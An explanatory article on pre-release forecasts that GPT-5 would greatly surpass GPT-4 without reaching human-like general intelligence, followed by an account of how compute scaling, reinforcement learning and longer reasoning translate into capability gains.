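# Forecasts that GPT-5 would far exceed GPT-4 yet stay far from human-like general intelligence

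## What was forecast for GPT-5 before its release

GPT-5 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Its predecessor, GPT-4, came out in March 2023. People were forecasting GPT-5's abilities before it existed. One common forecast was that it would far surpass GPT-4 but still fall well short of human general intelligence, because researchers had yet to find something that general intelligence needs. No single person originated this view. The people who came closest to it worded it differently and expressed different degrees of confidence, and some well-known people rejected one part of it or the other.

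### The GPT series

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each piece of text that might come next. Training sets the network's parameters, or weights, which are a vast set of adjustable numbers. The first and usually the largest stage of training is pretraining. The training program gives the network text that people have written, compares the network's prediction with the piece that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that piece more probable. It repeats this across a large part of the internet. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", and a transformer is the type of network that the series uses.

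A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further in a stage called post-training. Much of this stage now consists of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces attempts at a task, a program or a human rater scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer normally freezes the parameters after post-training, so what users type into the finished model does not change them.

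Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning single additions or multiplications, used to train a model. It rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text. Scaling means increasing all three while keeping the basic method the same. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4. Ravi Belani, who interviewed OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman for Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI [Entire Talk]* (2024), had heard that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and that GPT-4 had ten times as many and cost $400 million. Altman neither confirmed nor disputed the numbers, but he agreed that the cost would keep growing with each model.

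The way companies improved their models changed while people were forecasting GPT-5. In *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport attributes the celebrated gains of the models up to GPT-4 to greater size and more pretraining text. He says that companies kept scaling after GPT-4 but saw smaller gains, and that from about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, which brought improvements on narrower kinds of task. Someone who spoke of "GPT-5" in 2023 therefore usually meant a larger version of GPT-4, but by 2025 forecasters could no longer safely assume that a new model would be one.

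### What would count as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, loosely, AI with the breadth and adaptability of human thinking. OpenAI's Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A tool that a person has to steer at every step would not meet this definition, but a system that is very bad at many jobs still could. The definition covers only what a system can do, not how it learns or whether it has a body. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the mission of making AGI benefit everyone without defining the term.

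Other definitions are stricter. Digital Trends' *GPT-5 could soon change the world in one incredible way* (2023) defined AGI as the ability to comprehend and learn any task or idea that humans can. This definition covers "any" task rather than "most", and it requires the ability to learn, which OpenAI's Charter does not. A system trained in a thousand professions but unable to learn another might well meet OpenAI's definition but would not meet this one.

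Altman had once described AGI as software with the competence of a median human, but at Stanford he called that definition too loose to be useful. He said people really want to know when the economy and their own lives will change, and he could imagine systems with PhD-level ability in every field that didn't affect global economic growth for years. He had stopped giving a date for AGI. So people who disagree about whether GPT-5 would be "far from AGI" may expect the same capabilities from it but define AGI differently.

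### The gain, the gap and the reason

The forecast was that GPT-5 would be many times better than GPT-4 but remain far from human-like intelligence. The first claim compares GPT-5 with an older model and the second compares it with a person, so knowing the size of one difference tells you little about the other. Suppose GPT-4 gets 40% of the questions in an exam wrong and GPT-5 gets 4% wrong. That is a tenfold improvement by one reasonable measure, but it does not show whether GPT-5 can do anything the exam did not cover.

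People who expected GPT-5 to far exceed GPT-4 yet stay far from human-like general intelligence argued that general intelligence needs some capacity or discovery that scaling alone will not supply. If so, GPT-5 would fall short however much it improved on GPT-4. But someone could make the same forecast because they thought GPT-5 would be too small, and that a later, larger model built the same way would reach general intelligence with more money and time but no scientific discovery.

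A person can therefore hold either opinion about GPT-5 without holding the other, and prominent examples of both appeared between March and October 2023.

### AGI by December, or a plateau

On 27 March 2023, less than a month after GPT-4's release, the software entrepreneur Siqi Chen (blader, 2023) wrote on Twitter that he had "been told" GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. He did not say who had told him. News outlets reported the claim within days, including Fox Business in *New AI upgrade could be indistinguishable from humans* (2023). Fox Business asked OpenAI for comment and got no immediate reply.

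The thread is more modest than the headlines. In a follow-up, Chen said he did not mean that there was a consensus within OpenAI, only that "non zero people there believe it will get there". He called AGI a continuum and expected GPT-5 to qualify for "some reasonable definition of it". One person who replied guessed that a fifth of the world would already call GPT-4 AGI, which shows that people who forecast AGI commit themselves to little while its definition is unsettled. Near the end of the thread, someone, apparently Chen again, wrote that self-prompting, outside tools and "continuous gradient descent" (parameters that keep adjusting after training) would cover the rest of the way.

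The schedule was certainly wrong. Two days after Chen's post, Bourne (2023) pointed out in *OpenAI in hot seat over GPT-4 successor ambitions* that OpenAI's leaders had already said they had not begun training GPT-5. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee the same thing and added that OpenAI had no plans to start within six months. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, was sitting next to him and recalled the remark that autumn in *What if GPT-5 didn’t meet expectations?*. OpenAI had only recently announced that it had begun training its next model when the journalist Nicholas Thompson brought up the announcement in 2024, in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*. By then, the date Chen's informant had given for the end of training had already passed.

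Microsoft founder Bill Gates, by contrast, told the German business newspaper *Handelsblatt* in October 2023 that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had levelled off. BizPac Review (2023) translated his words as "We have reached a plateau." According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, were convinced otherwise and that he could be wrong. He was comparing progress with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a high standard because it spans two generations. He also expected lower costs and fewer errors over the next two to five years, enough for uses in medicine, and users could experience those gains as steady improvement despite the plateau.

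In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus thought Gates's remark was a big deal because Gates probably had access to drafts of GPT-5, given his stake in Microsoft and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. But if OpenAI kept to what Altman had told the Senate, GPT-5 was not in training in October 2023, and Gates was extrapolating from GPT-4 like everybody else. Gates had also misjudged OpenAI's approach before. He told *Forbes* that February that he had not believed it would scale without explicit symbolic logic, and that the company had since persuaded him otherwise. Press reports of the *Handelsblatt* interview do not include his view on AGI or anything specific he thought the models lacked.

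### Another breakthrough

Altman made the best-known statement that AGI would need more than scaling in November 2023, a few days after the coverage of Gates. He was in Cambridge to accept the Hawking Fellowship on behalf of OpenAI's team, and a student asked whether further scaling of language models would lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI* quotes him as saying that OpenAI could push language models "quite a lot" and would do so, and that it could keep climbing its current hill, "and the peak of that is still pretty far away". But he added, "I think we need another breakthrough." He allowed that the rest might emerge if scaling were pushed extremely far, but "within reason" he did not expect it to produce something he regarded as critical to a general intelligence.

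His test was whether a system could discover new physics, and he changed terms as he gave it. "Let's use the word superintelligence now," he said, and a system that could not discover novel physics would not deserve that word. This is a much higher standard than the one the student had asked about. Very few people have ever discovered new physics, so a machine that fails the test may still match an ordinary person at everything that person does.

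Altman argued that pretraining rewards a model for reproducing what people have written, and since no text contains an undiscovered law of nature, getting better at reproducing text is no reason to expect that a model will find one. The reasoning is decent, but new results often come from combining old ones, and all the old ones are in the text. The argument also applies only to imitation. Reinforcement learning rewards an attempt because it works, whether or not anyone has ever written it down, and it became central to these models in the two years after Altman spoke.

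Altman did not say what the breakthrough would be. He asked what one must add to a language model so that the system can discover new physics, and called the answer OpenAI's "next quest". Marcus, who had suggested in a 2022 essay that deep learning might be approaching a wall, translated Altman's remark as "Deep learning is hitting a wall". Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, translated it as diminishing returns from scaling models that generate text piece by piece. LeCun still regarded deep learning as the right foundation but wanted different architectures and training goals on top of it. All three agreed that something was missing, but not on what it was. Both translations were also harsher than Altman's remark, since he had said that the peak was still far off.

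Altman did not mention GPT-5 specifically in that answer. He discussed it in spring 2024, when Belani asked him at Stanford what excited him most about it. Altman replied that it would be smarter, which he admitted sounded like a dodge, and then that one could say "with a high degree of scientific certainty" that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter than GPT 4". He expected the same of GPT-6 over GPT-5, and told the students that GPT-4 was the dumbest model they would ever have to use again. Altman made the full claim only across the two talks, and he gave no number in either.

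### Nearly 100 times

In early September 2024, Tadao Nagasaki, who headed OpenAI's Japanese subsidiary, spoke at the KDDI Summit, a business conference in Tokyo. He said a coming model he called "GPT Next" "will evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements". OODA Loop took this wording from a machine translation of a report in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. His slide showed a "GPT-3 Era" in 2021, a "GPT-4 Era" in 2023, "GPT Next" in 2024 and "Future Models" in "202x".

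Nagasaki did not say what would increase a hundredfold, and press reports interpreted the figure differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) took it as a hundredfold increase in performance, on a chart where GPT-3 and GPT-4 stood fairly close together and GPT Next far above them. DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about “GPT Next* (2024) suggested it meant processing power but said it was nearly impossible to tell. TelecomLive's *OpenAI Japan CEO opens up about GPT-Next* reported nearly the opposite, that the boost would come from better architecture and not from vast computing resources. The baseline is also unclear, since "predecessors", the word in DailyAI's version of the sentence, could mean GPT-4 alone or the whole series. These interpretations amount to very different forecasts. A developer with enough money and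 chips can buy a hundred times the computing power, but a hundredfold rise in intelligence has no agreed meaning because there is no unit for measuring it.

OpenAI soon backed away, telling Mashable that "GPT Next" was a placeholder rather than an actual product and that the graph was only illustrative, as Dataconomy (2024) reported. The Decoder found this a bit naive, with some justice, since an audience that sees the same steep curve on three stages will take it for a forecast. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, had shown a similar picture at his company's developer conference in May. So had OpenAI's Romain Huet at the VivaTech fair in Paris; Tom's Guide's *Is OpenAI scrapping GPT-5?* mentions his slide. Still, the slide was titled "OpenAI Vision", and nobody has produced a calculation behind the factor of 100, so it is best read as a statement of enthusiasm. The reports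 do not have Nagasaki saying anything about the remaining distance from human intelligence, so he is a source only for the large multiple.

### Marcus's seven predictions

Marcus was the one who predicted, about GPT-5 by name, that the model would far exceed GPT-4 but stay far from human-like general intelligence, and who also named an ingredient still missing. In *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*, Marcus (2025) guaranteed that minds would be blown and that the model would "totally eclipse GPT-4", then added seven "darker predictions".

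The essay predates GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025. It describes the model as about to drop, and a blog reposted it on release day. Marcus (2025), in *GPT-5: Overdue, overhyped and underwhelming*, published on 9 August, refers to what he had anticipated "two weeks ago", which puts the essay in late July.

In short form, he predicted:

1. GPT-5 would still make stupid errors, and users would not be able to tell in advance where.
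2. Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would stay unreliable, above all in long and complex scenarios, even as it solved many individual items from older benchmarks.
3. Hallucinations, meaning fluent statements that are false, would remain common and easy to provoke.
4. Programmers would not be able to connect its output to a database or a virtual assistant and get predictable results.
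5. It would not be a general intelligence able to take on arbitrary tasks. Without outside aids it would not beat Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, and it would not reliably drive a car or guide a versatile household robot.
6. Alignment, the match between what people want and what the machine does, would remain unsolved.
7. When AGI came, language models would turn out to be only part of the solution.

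The last item is a prediction about the field over a decade or more, so the list contains only six predicted failings of GPT-5. The items about Cicero and the car are clear tests, because a sceptic and an enthusiast could agree on the outcomes. Other items are harder to check because they use the vague terms "common", "reliably" and "a significant number". Marcus attached no rates to these terms, so he could claim success on several items with almost any model that still makes mistakes.

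He was far more definite than Altman about what was missing. He said trustworthy AI would need "genuinely new architectures that incorporate explicit knowledge and world models at their very core". A world model is an internal model of how a situation changes over time and in response to actions. He also wanted explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

At the end of the essay, Marcus revealed that all but the opening paragraph and closing section came from an essay about GPT-4 that he had published on Christmas Day 2022. He had replaced "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" and trimmed a few lines. The older text, in the version carried by Communications of the ACM, attributes the expected failures to "an inability to construct internal models of how the world works", and makes them conditional on GPT-4 having essentially the same architecture as GPT-3. Reusing the text fairly illustrates that a whole generation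 of progress had not obliged him to revise his list. It also weakens the essay as evidence of what he expected from GPT-5. The sentence about a total eclipse originally compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, and in autumn 2023 he had suggested that OpenAI had run early tests for GPT-5 and not liked the results. He did stand by his forecast of a large improvement, though. In his piece of 9 August, he wrote that the prediction he had got most deeply wrong was that OpenAI would save the name GPT-5 for something truly remarkable.

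Marcus had been confident for longer, and more consistently, that GPT-5 would remain far from human-like general intelligence. In his predictions for 2025, he listed under "high confidence" that AGI would not arrive that year, whereas Elon Musk guessed that a system smarter than any single human would probably exist around the end of 2025.

Unlike these forecasts, The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5* expected the public to be disappointed even though the model would be good. This was partly because of OpenAI's own hype and partly because the improvement would be at the upper limit of what the model could do, where few people apart from, say, a world-class mathematician could check it. On release day, Krietzberg (2025), in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5*, quoted an AI researcher who called the model a disappointment relative to what people were expecting, but did not mean that it had failed to improve.

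| Speaker | Date | Gain expected over GPT-4 | Gap to human-like intelligence expected | Ingredient named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siqi Chen | 27 March 2023 | Enough to reach AGI | None, on "some reasonable definition" | Self-prompting, tools and continued learning (apparently his) |
| Bill Gates | October 2023 | Small | No view reported | None reported |
| Sam Altman | November 2023 and spring 2024 | "A lot smarter", no figure | Yes, from scaling language models alone | "Another breakthrough", not specified |
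| Tadao Nagasaki | September 2024 | "Nearly 100 times", quantity undefined | No view reported | None reported |
| Gary Marcus | Late July 2025 | "Totally eclipse GPT-4" | Yes, with six lasting failings | Explicit knowledge, world models, tools for reasoning and planning |

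## How a multiple of computing power becomes a gain in capability

A forecast like Nagasaki's, that a model will be "100 times better", means nothing without a stated measure. That measure could be, for example, parameters, training compute, effective compute, benchmark score, or the length of task a model can finish.

### Units for "better"

The number of parameters is the easiest measure of a model's scale to count, and probably the worst guide to its capability. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). An older model, Gopher, used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests with a quarter of the parameters.

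Training a standard transformer takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so increasing both tenfold increases training compute 100-fold. But training compute measures only how much computation went into a model, not how efficiently the developer used it.

Effective compute corrects for this by multiplying training compute by the gain from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the old prediction error with half the arithmetic, effective compute doubles for the same money. Chinchilla's recipe is one such improvement. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to it multiplies effective compute by 1.75 for a model on the scale of GPT-2 and by 4 for one on the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Counting all algorithmic improvements, the paper estimates that effective compute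 doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The central estimate implies growth by a factor of about 2.7 each year. At that pace, algorithms alone would bring an elevenfold gain in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a developer would need only nine times the arithmetic to claim 100 times the effective compute. The interval allows a gain of anything from four times to nearly 90 times over the same period, so the reliability of a claim about effective compute depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress used.

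Benchmark scores measure ability more directly, but they stop at 100%. A model that scores 40% cannot score 100 times more, so anyone who wants a large multiple has to count errors or convert the score to another scale. The choice of scale can also determine whether the trend is predictable. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents to play two computer games and could not reliably extrapolate the agents' raw scores to larger amounts of compute. They then compared every pair of agents level by level, counted the higher score as a win, and computed Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The ratings rose predictably, by 224 points for each tenfold increase in compute in one game and 241 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means that an agent wins about four times in five against one trained with a tenth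 of the compute.

Task length has no upper limit as a measure of capability, and it is closer to what an employer would mean by "better". The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. A hundredfold increase would take a model from five-minute tasks to tasks that fill a working day.

### What 100 times the compute does to prediction error

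The loss, L, is a model's average penalty in pretraining for giving too little probability to the token that actually came next. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their losses to a formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants the researchers estimated from the results. The term A/N^α is the loss due to the network's limited size, and α sets how fast that loss shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β does the same for the limited amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinite network and infinite text. It estimates the entropy of text, the unpredictability that no predictor can remove, which exists because a writer who could have put "large" sometimes puts "big". The other two terms together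 are the reducible part of the loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Ten times the parameters divides the second term by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times the text divides the third by 10^0.28, or about 1.9. So 100 times the compute cuts the reducible part of the loss roughly in half. For a model of Chinchilla's size, the reducible part falls from 0.247 to 0.124, but the whole loss falls only from 1.94 to 1.81, because most of it is E. The average uncertainty about the next token then equals a choice among about 6.1 equally likely tokens, down from about 6.9.

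The published constants were slightly wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the colours in a published graph and refitted the formula. The old constants fitted the points badly and implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues had trained Chinchilla with 20 and their two other methods supported 20. Part of the problem came from rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rest arose because Hoffmann's team averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter.

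| Fit | E | α | β | Loss at Chinchilla's size | Loss with 100 times the compute | Share of reducible loss left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 50% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 1.89 | 44% |

The rule of thumb therefore still holds after the correction. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that another possible flaw, ambiguity of up to 15.2% in the models' parameter counts, did not meaningfully change the main results either.

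Each halving of the reducible loss takes roughly 100 times as much compute, so by this measure a model with 100 times the compute is about twice as good. Making the reducible loss ten times smaller would take between 400,000 and 4 million times the compute, depending on the fit, and making it 100 times smaller would take more than 100 billion times.

E is the lowest possible loss in predicting text. It doesn't mark human-level performance, because the formula includes no measurements of people. A model that reached E would predict the writing of physicists, poets and teenagers as well as anything could, which no human does, but it might still be unable to drive a car or learn a new job. The gap between a model's loss and E therefore doesn't measure how far the model is from general intelligence.

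The formula is also a poor guide to the size of a company's next model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects many users may train a smaller model on far more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

### How small gains become long tasks

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can finish. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^n. The model succeeds half the time when p^n = 0.5, or n = ln 0.5 / ln p. This is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 138 at p = 0.995. The second model can therefore handle tasks twice as long, though a user watching single steps would struggle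 to tell 99% from 99.5%.

When p is close to 1, n is approximately 0.69/(1 − p), so task length is inversely proportional to the error rate per step. For tasks 100 times as long, the error rate must be 1/100 as high.

*The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) describes a version of this model that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, had applied to AI agents. It assumes a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time should then complete one-minute tasks 99% of the time. Ord now thinks later work by Gus Hamilton shows "pretty convincingly" that the failure rate declines over the course of a task. This matters most to people who need high reliability, because Hamilton's estimates of the task length that agents complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20 from those of METR, which publishes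 the best-known time horizons.

The scaling law alone can't be used to forecast task length, because prediction error and step error are different quantities. The loss averages prediction error over every token, including the many where the model only has to guess between "large" and "big". Step error counts only the mistakes that ruin the task. It can fall faster or slower than the loss, and post-training can reduce it without making the model any better at predicting text from the internet. So 100 times the compute could halve the prediction error without doubling the length of task a model can complete.

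### LeCun's argument that errors must accumulate

LeCun used the same formula against language models in 2023. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), he argued that if each token has probability e of being wrong, the chance that all n tokens are right is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer is free of errors 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is free of errors about once in 22,000 attempts. On this view, the problem comes from generating text one token at a time, and a better model of the same kind only postpones it.

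Several experiments partly support the worry. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024), models predicted the last digit of an answer more accurately when given the correct earlier digits than when they had to generate the whole number. One explanation is that models learned to continue whatever text they are given, so they follow wrong text with more wrong text. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on long repetitive tasks stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length, then fell faster than the exponential decline in LeCun's formula, because earlier steps affected the error rate of later ones. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) proposes that small inaccuracies inside the network add up over the text until they produce a wrong token. Its two-parameter formula closely matched the errors of three models on eight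 simple tasks, over about 200,000 prompts.

But the formula assumes that errors are independent and can't be undone, and neither assumption holds in general. The model reads its own output before producing each new token, so it can notice a mistake and correct it. If it corrects nine mistakes in ten, the rate of mistakes that ruin the result falls tenfold, and the length it can manage rises tenfold. *Beyond Exponential Decay* cites cases where error rates fall at certain points in a sequence. It also notes that the most common answer among several attempts is often more accurate than a single attempt, which would be odd if every attempt decayed at the same rate. A good early step can also make many later ones easier. For such reasons, *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) treats p^n as an aid to intuition, not a precise bound.

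Models that reason at length offer a fairly direct test of LeCun's formula, which implies that they should do worse the more they write. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models, each with 32 billion parameters, on AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, allowing between 500 and 16,000 tokens per problem. With 500 tokens, the models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems. Accuracy rose until about 12,000 tokens and then fell, so up to that point the extra reasoning helped more than accumulating errors hurt. LeCun's formula describes a model that never reviews its work, and it does not prove that errors must accumulate in one that does.

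### Returns to reinforcement learning

Pretraining corrects the network at every token. Reinforcement learning often supplies a single score for an attempt that is thousands of tokens long, so the network has far less to learn from for the same amount of arithmetic. The returns also seem to follow a different curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on RL experiments, mainly with mathematics problems, and fitted this formula to the share of problems a model solves:

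R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, C is the RL compute, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. A is the ceiling on the success rate, and B controls how steeply the model approaches it. Both are unrelated to the constants in Hoffmann's law. The curve rises slowly, then quickly, then flattens.

Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run and correctly predicted the results of the next 50,000. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 61%. Any success rate has to flatten as it nears 100%, so the S-shape comes partly from the choice of unit, but 61% is well below that limit. This ceiling applies only to that model, recipe and set of problems. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, and using a larger model also raised it. Most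 of the other changes they tried only got the model to about the same ceiling sooner.

Researchers have not settled the shape of the curve relating compute to capability. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a power law to reinforcement learning on mathematics with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and found that larger models learned more from each unit of compute. Zheng and colleagues found that Elo ratings in games rose steadily with compute, but they doubt that every task has a scaling law.

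The gain from RL also depends on the pretraining before it. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied the two stages together using chess, because a program can verify every move and small models need little enough computing power to be trained many times. The researchers pretrained networks on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used RL to reward them for solving puzzles. The loss after pretraining predicted performance after RL well, and networks with more pretraining improved faster under RL. When the total budget was small, the best split gave nearly all of it to pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for RL rose, from 5% to 32% for a network of 20 million parameters. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes led the network to correct moves it had almost never played before,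 though it also reinforced some wrong ones. A one-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same dependence on pretraining.

### Returns to longer thinking, and Ord's estimate

The last place to spend compute is at run time, when the model reasons before it answers. The user or the company pays for this compute with every question, whereas training is a one-time expense. Run-time reasoning is closely linked to RL, which teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of reasoning.

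In October 2025, Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* compared the gains from run-time compute and RL compute, using a chart that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME problems, 100 times the run-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The line for RL compute is half as steep, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The training curve for o3, the successor to o1, fitted this pattern, rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

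Ord then made what he called an educated guess about pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 had taken about 100 times more pretraining compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching such a step at run time takes about 1,000 times more compute. If RL needs twice as many powers of ten as run-time thinking, the same step needs about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. Companies had managed the first millionfold increase because they started from almost nothing. Ord reckoned that it had at most doubled the total cost of training, but the next would multiply that cost by a million.

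Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL's gains come largely from longer reasoning but disputes how much can be inferred from the slope. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axes, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used older method. If OpenAI's slope doubled too, Ord's factor of 10,000 would shrink to 100. Epoch AI acknowledges that those experiments used far less compute than o1 and o3, so they cast doubt on the 10,000 without establishing 100 as the correct figure.

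Its other objection concerns cost. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Allowing for the higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that, overall, the cost of any given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, although it concedes that benchmarks may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. Ord's argument is about the cost of advancing the frontier, so both can be right, because the newest ability may be very expensive when it first appears and affordable two years later.

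Ord has since softened his view. In February 2026 he expected added compute's contribution to AI progress to fall by about half, with appreciable slowing from 2027. He saw room for two more tenfold increases in RL, whereas the previous October he had expected cheap scaling to end after one. He also warns that RL works mainly on tasks whose answers a program can verify and that companies care about enough to train on, so benchmarks of such tasks now overstate progress elsewhere.

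Measurements from 2026 show that longer thinking helps less and less. *GIM* (2026) tested many models on the same questions at different thinking settings. Moving Claude 4.6 Opus from low to high was enough to raise a 50% chance of a correct answer to about 72%, but GPT 5.4 Pro gained almost nothing from the step above high. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens and compared them with the crude alternative of starting afresh many times and keeping the best result. With ten times as many fresh starts, the odds are ten to one that the larger set contains the better result, which is equivalent to a gain of 400 Elo points. The agents kept improving throughout, but late in a long session they gained less than they would have from fresh starts.

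*Think Fast* (2026) estimates that a problem that takes a person ten times as long to solve requires about 15 times as many reasoning tokens. If costs for such problems fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates, it would take 14 to 20 months for the longer problem to cost what the shorter one costs now.

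## What GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, and what it did not

### Training compute

OpenAI has not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4 or GPT-5, so outsiders have to estimate it. The research institute Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, based on the hardware OpenAI used and how long training took, and 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI labels both figures low-precision. When developers reveal too little about a model, Epoch AI estimates its compute from benchmark scores. In a check on models of known compute, this method's estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

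The best evidence about GPT-5's training compute is Epoch AI's judgment, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), that GPT-4.5 very likely used more. GPT-4.5 is estimated to have used about three times GPT-4's compute, which would be the upper limit for GPT-5. A working figure of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly two and a half times GPT-4's compute, fits under that limit, but it is an assumption. Even if GPT-4.5 used double the estimate, GPT-5 would have used at most about six times as much compute as GPT-4.

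This broke the earlier pattern of about 100 times more compute for each whole-numbered generation, because post-training had become a better use of extra compute. Developers had typically spent about 100 times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason at length, and Epoch AI estimates that tripling the small post-training budget then helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, the same $2 million of post-training would give equal performance after $20 million of pretraining. Epoch AI calls this tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies with the benchmark.

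OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to GPT-4.5, or kept post-training a smaller model until it had used as much compute as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the data and the spare computing power for experiments. Reinforcement learning costs more with a larger model, and developers need many trial runs to find a recipe that works. Anthropic's models had also been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI believes GPT-4.5 was probably an earlier attempt at GPT-5. It expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

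These estimates cover only the final training run. Using press projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, experiments included, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. What counts as part of a training run is also partly a matter of convention. If a large model writes training text for a small one, one could reasonably count some of the large model's compute toward the small one's training.

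In 2023, most people were picturing a GPT-4 scaled up 100 times, which would have taken about 2 × 10^27 FLOP to train, some 40 times the working figure for GPT-5. GPT-5's release in August 2025 therefore did not show whether such a model would approach general intelligence, as some expected, or stall, as others did.

### Effective compute

Including algorithmic improvements brings the multiple much closer to 100. On the central estimate given earlier, better algorithms contributed a factor of about 11 between the two models. Multiplying that by the 2.5-fold increase in training compute gives GPT-5 about 27 times GPT-4's effective compute. The 95% interval for algorithmic progress gives a range of about 10 to 220. If algorithms instead improved three- to sixfold a year, the range is 35 to 185. Nobody has measured any of these multiples, and each combines a guess about GPT-5's compute with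 a very uncertain rate of progress.

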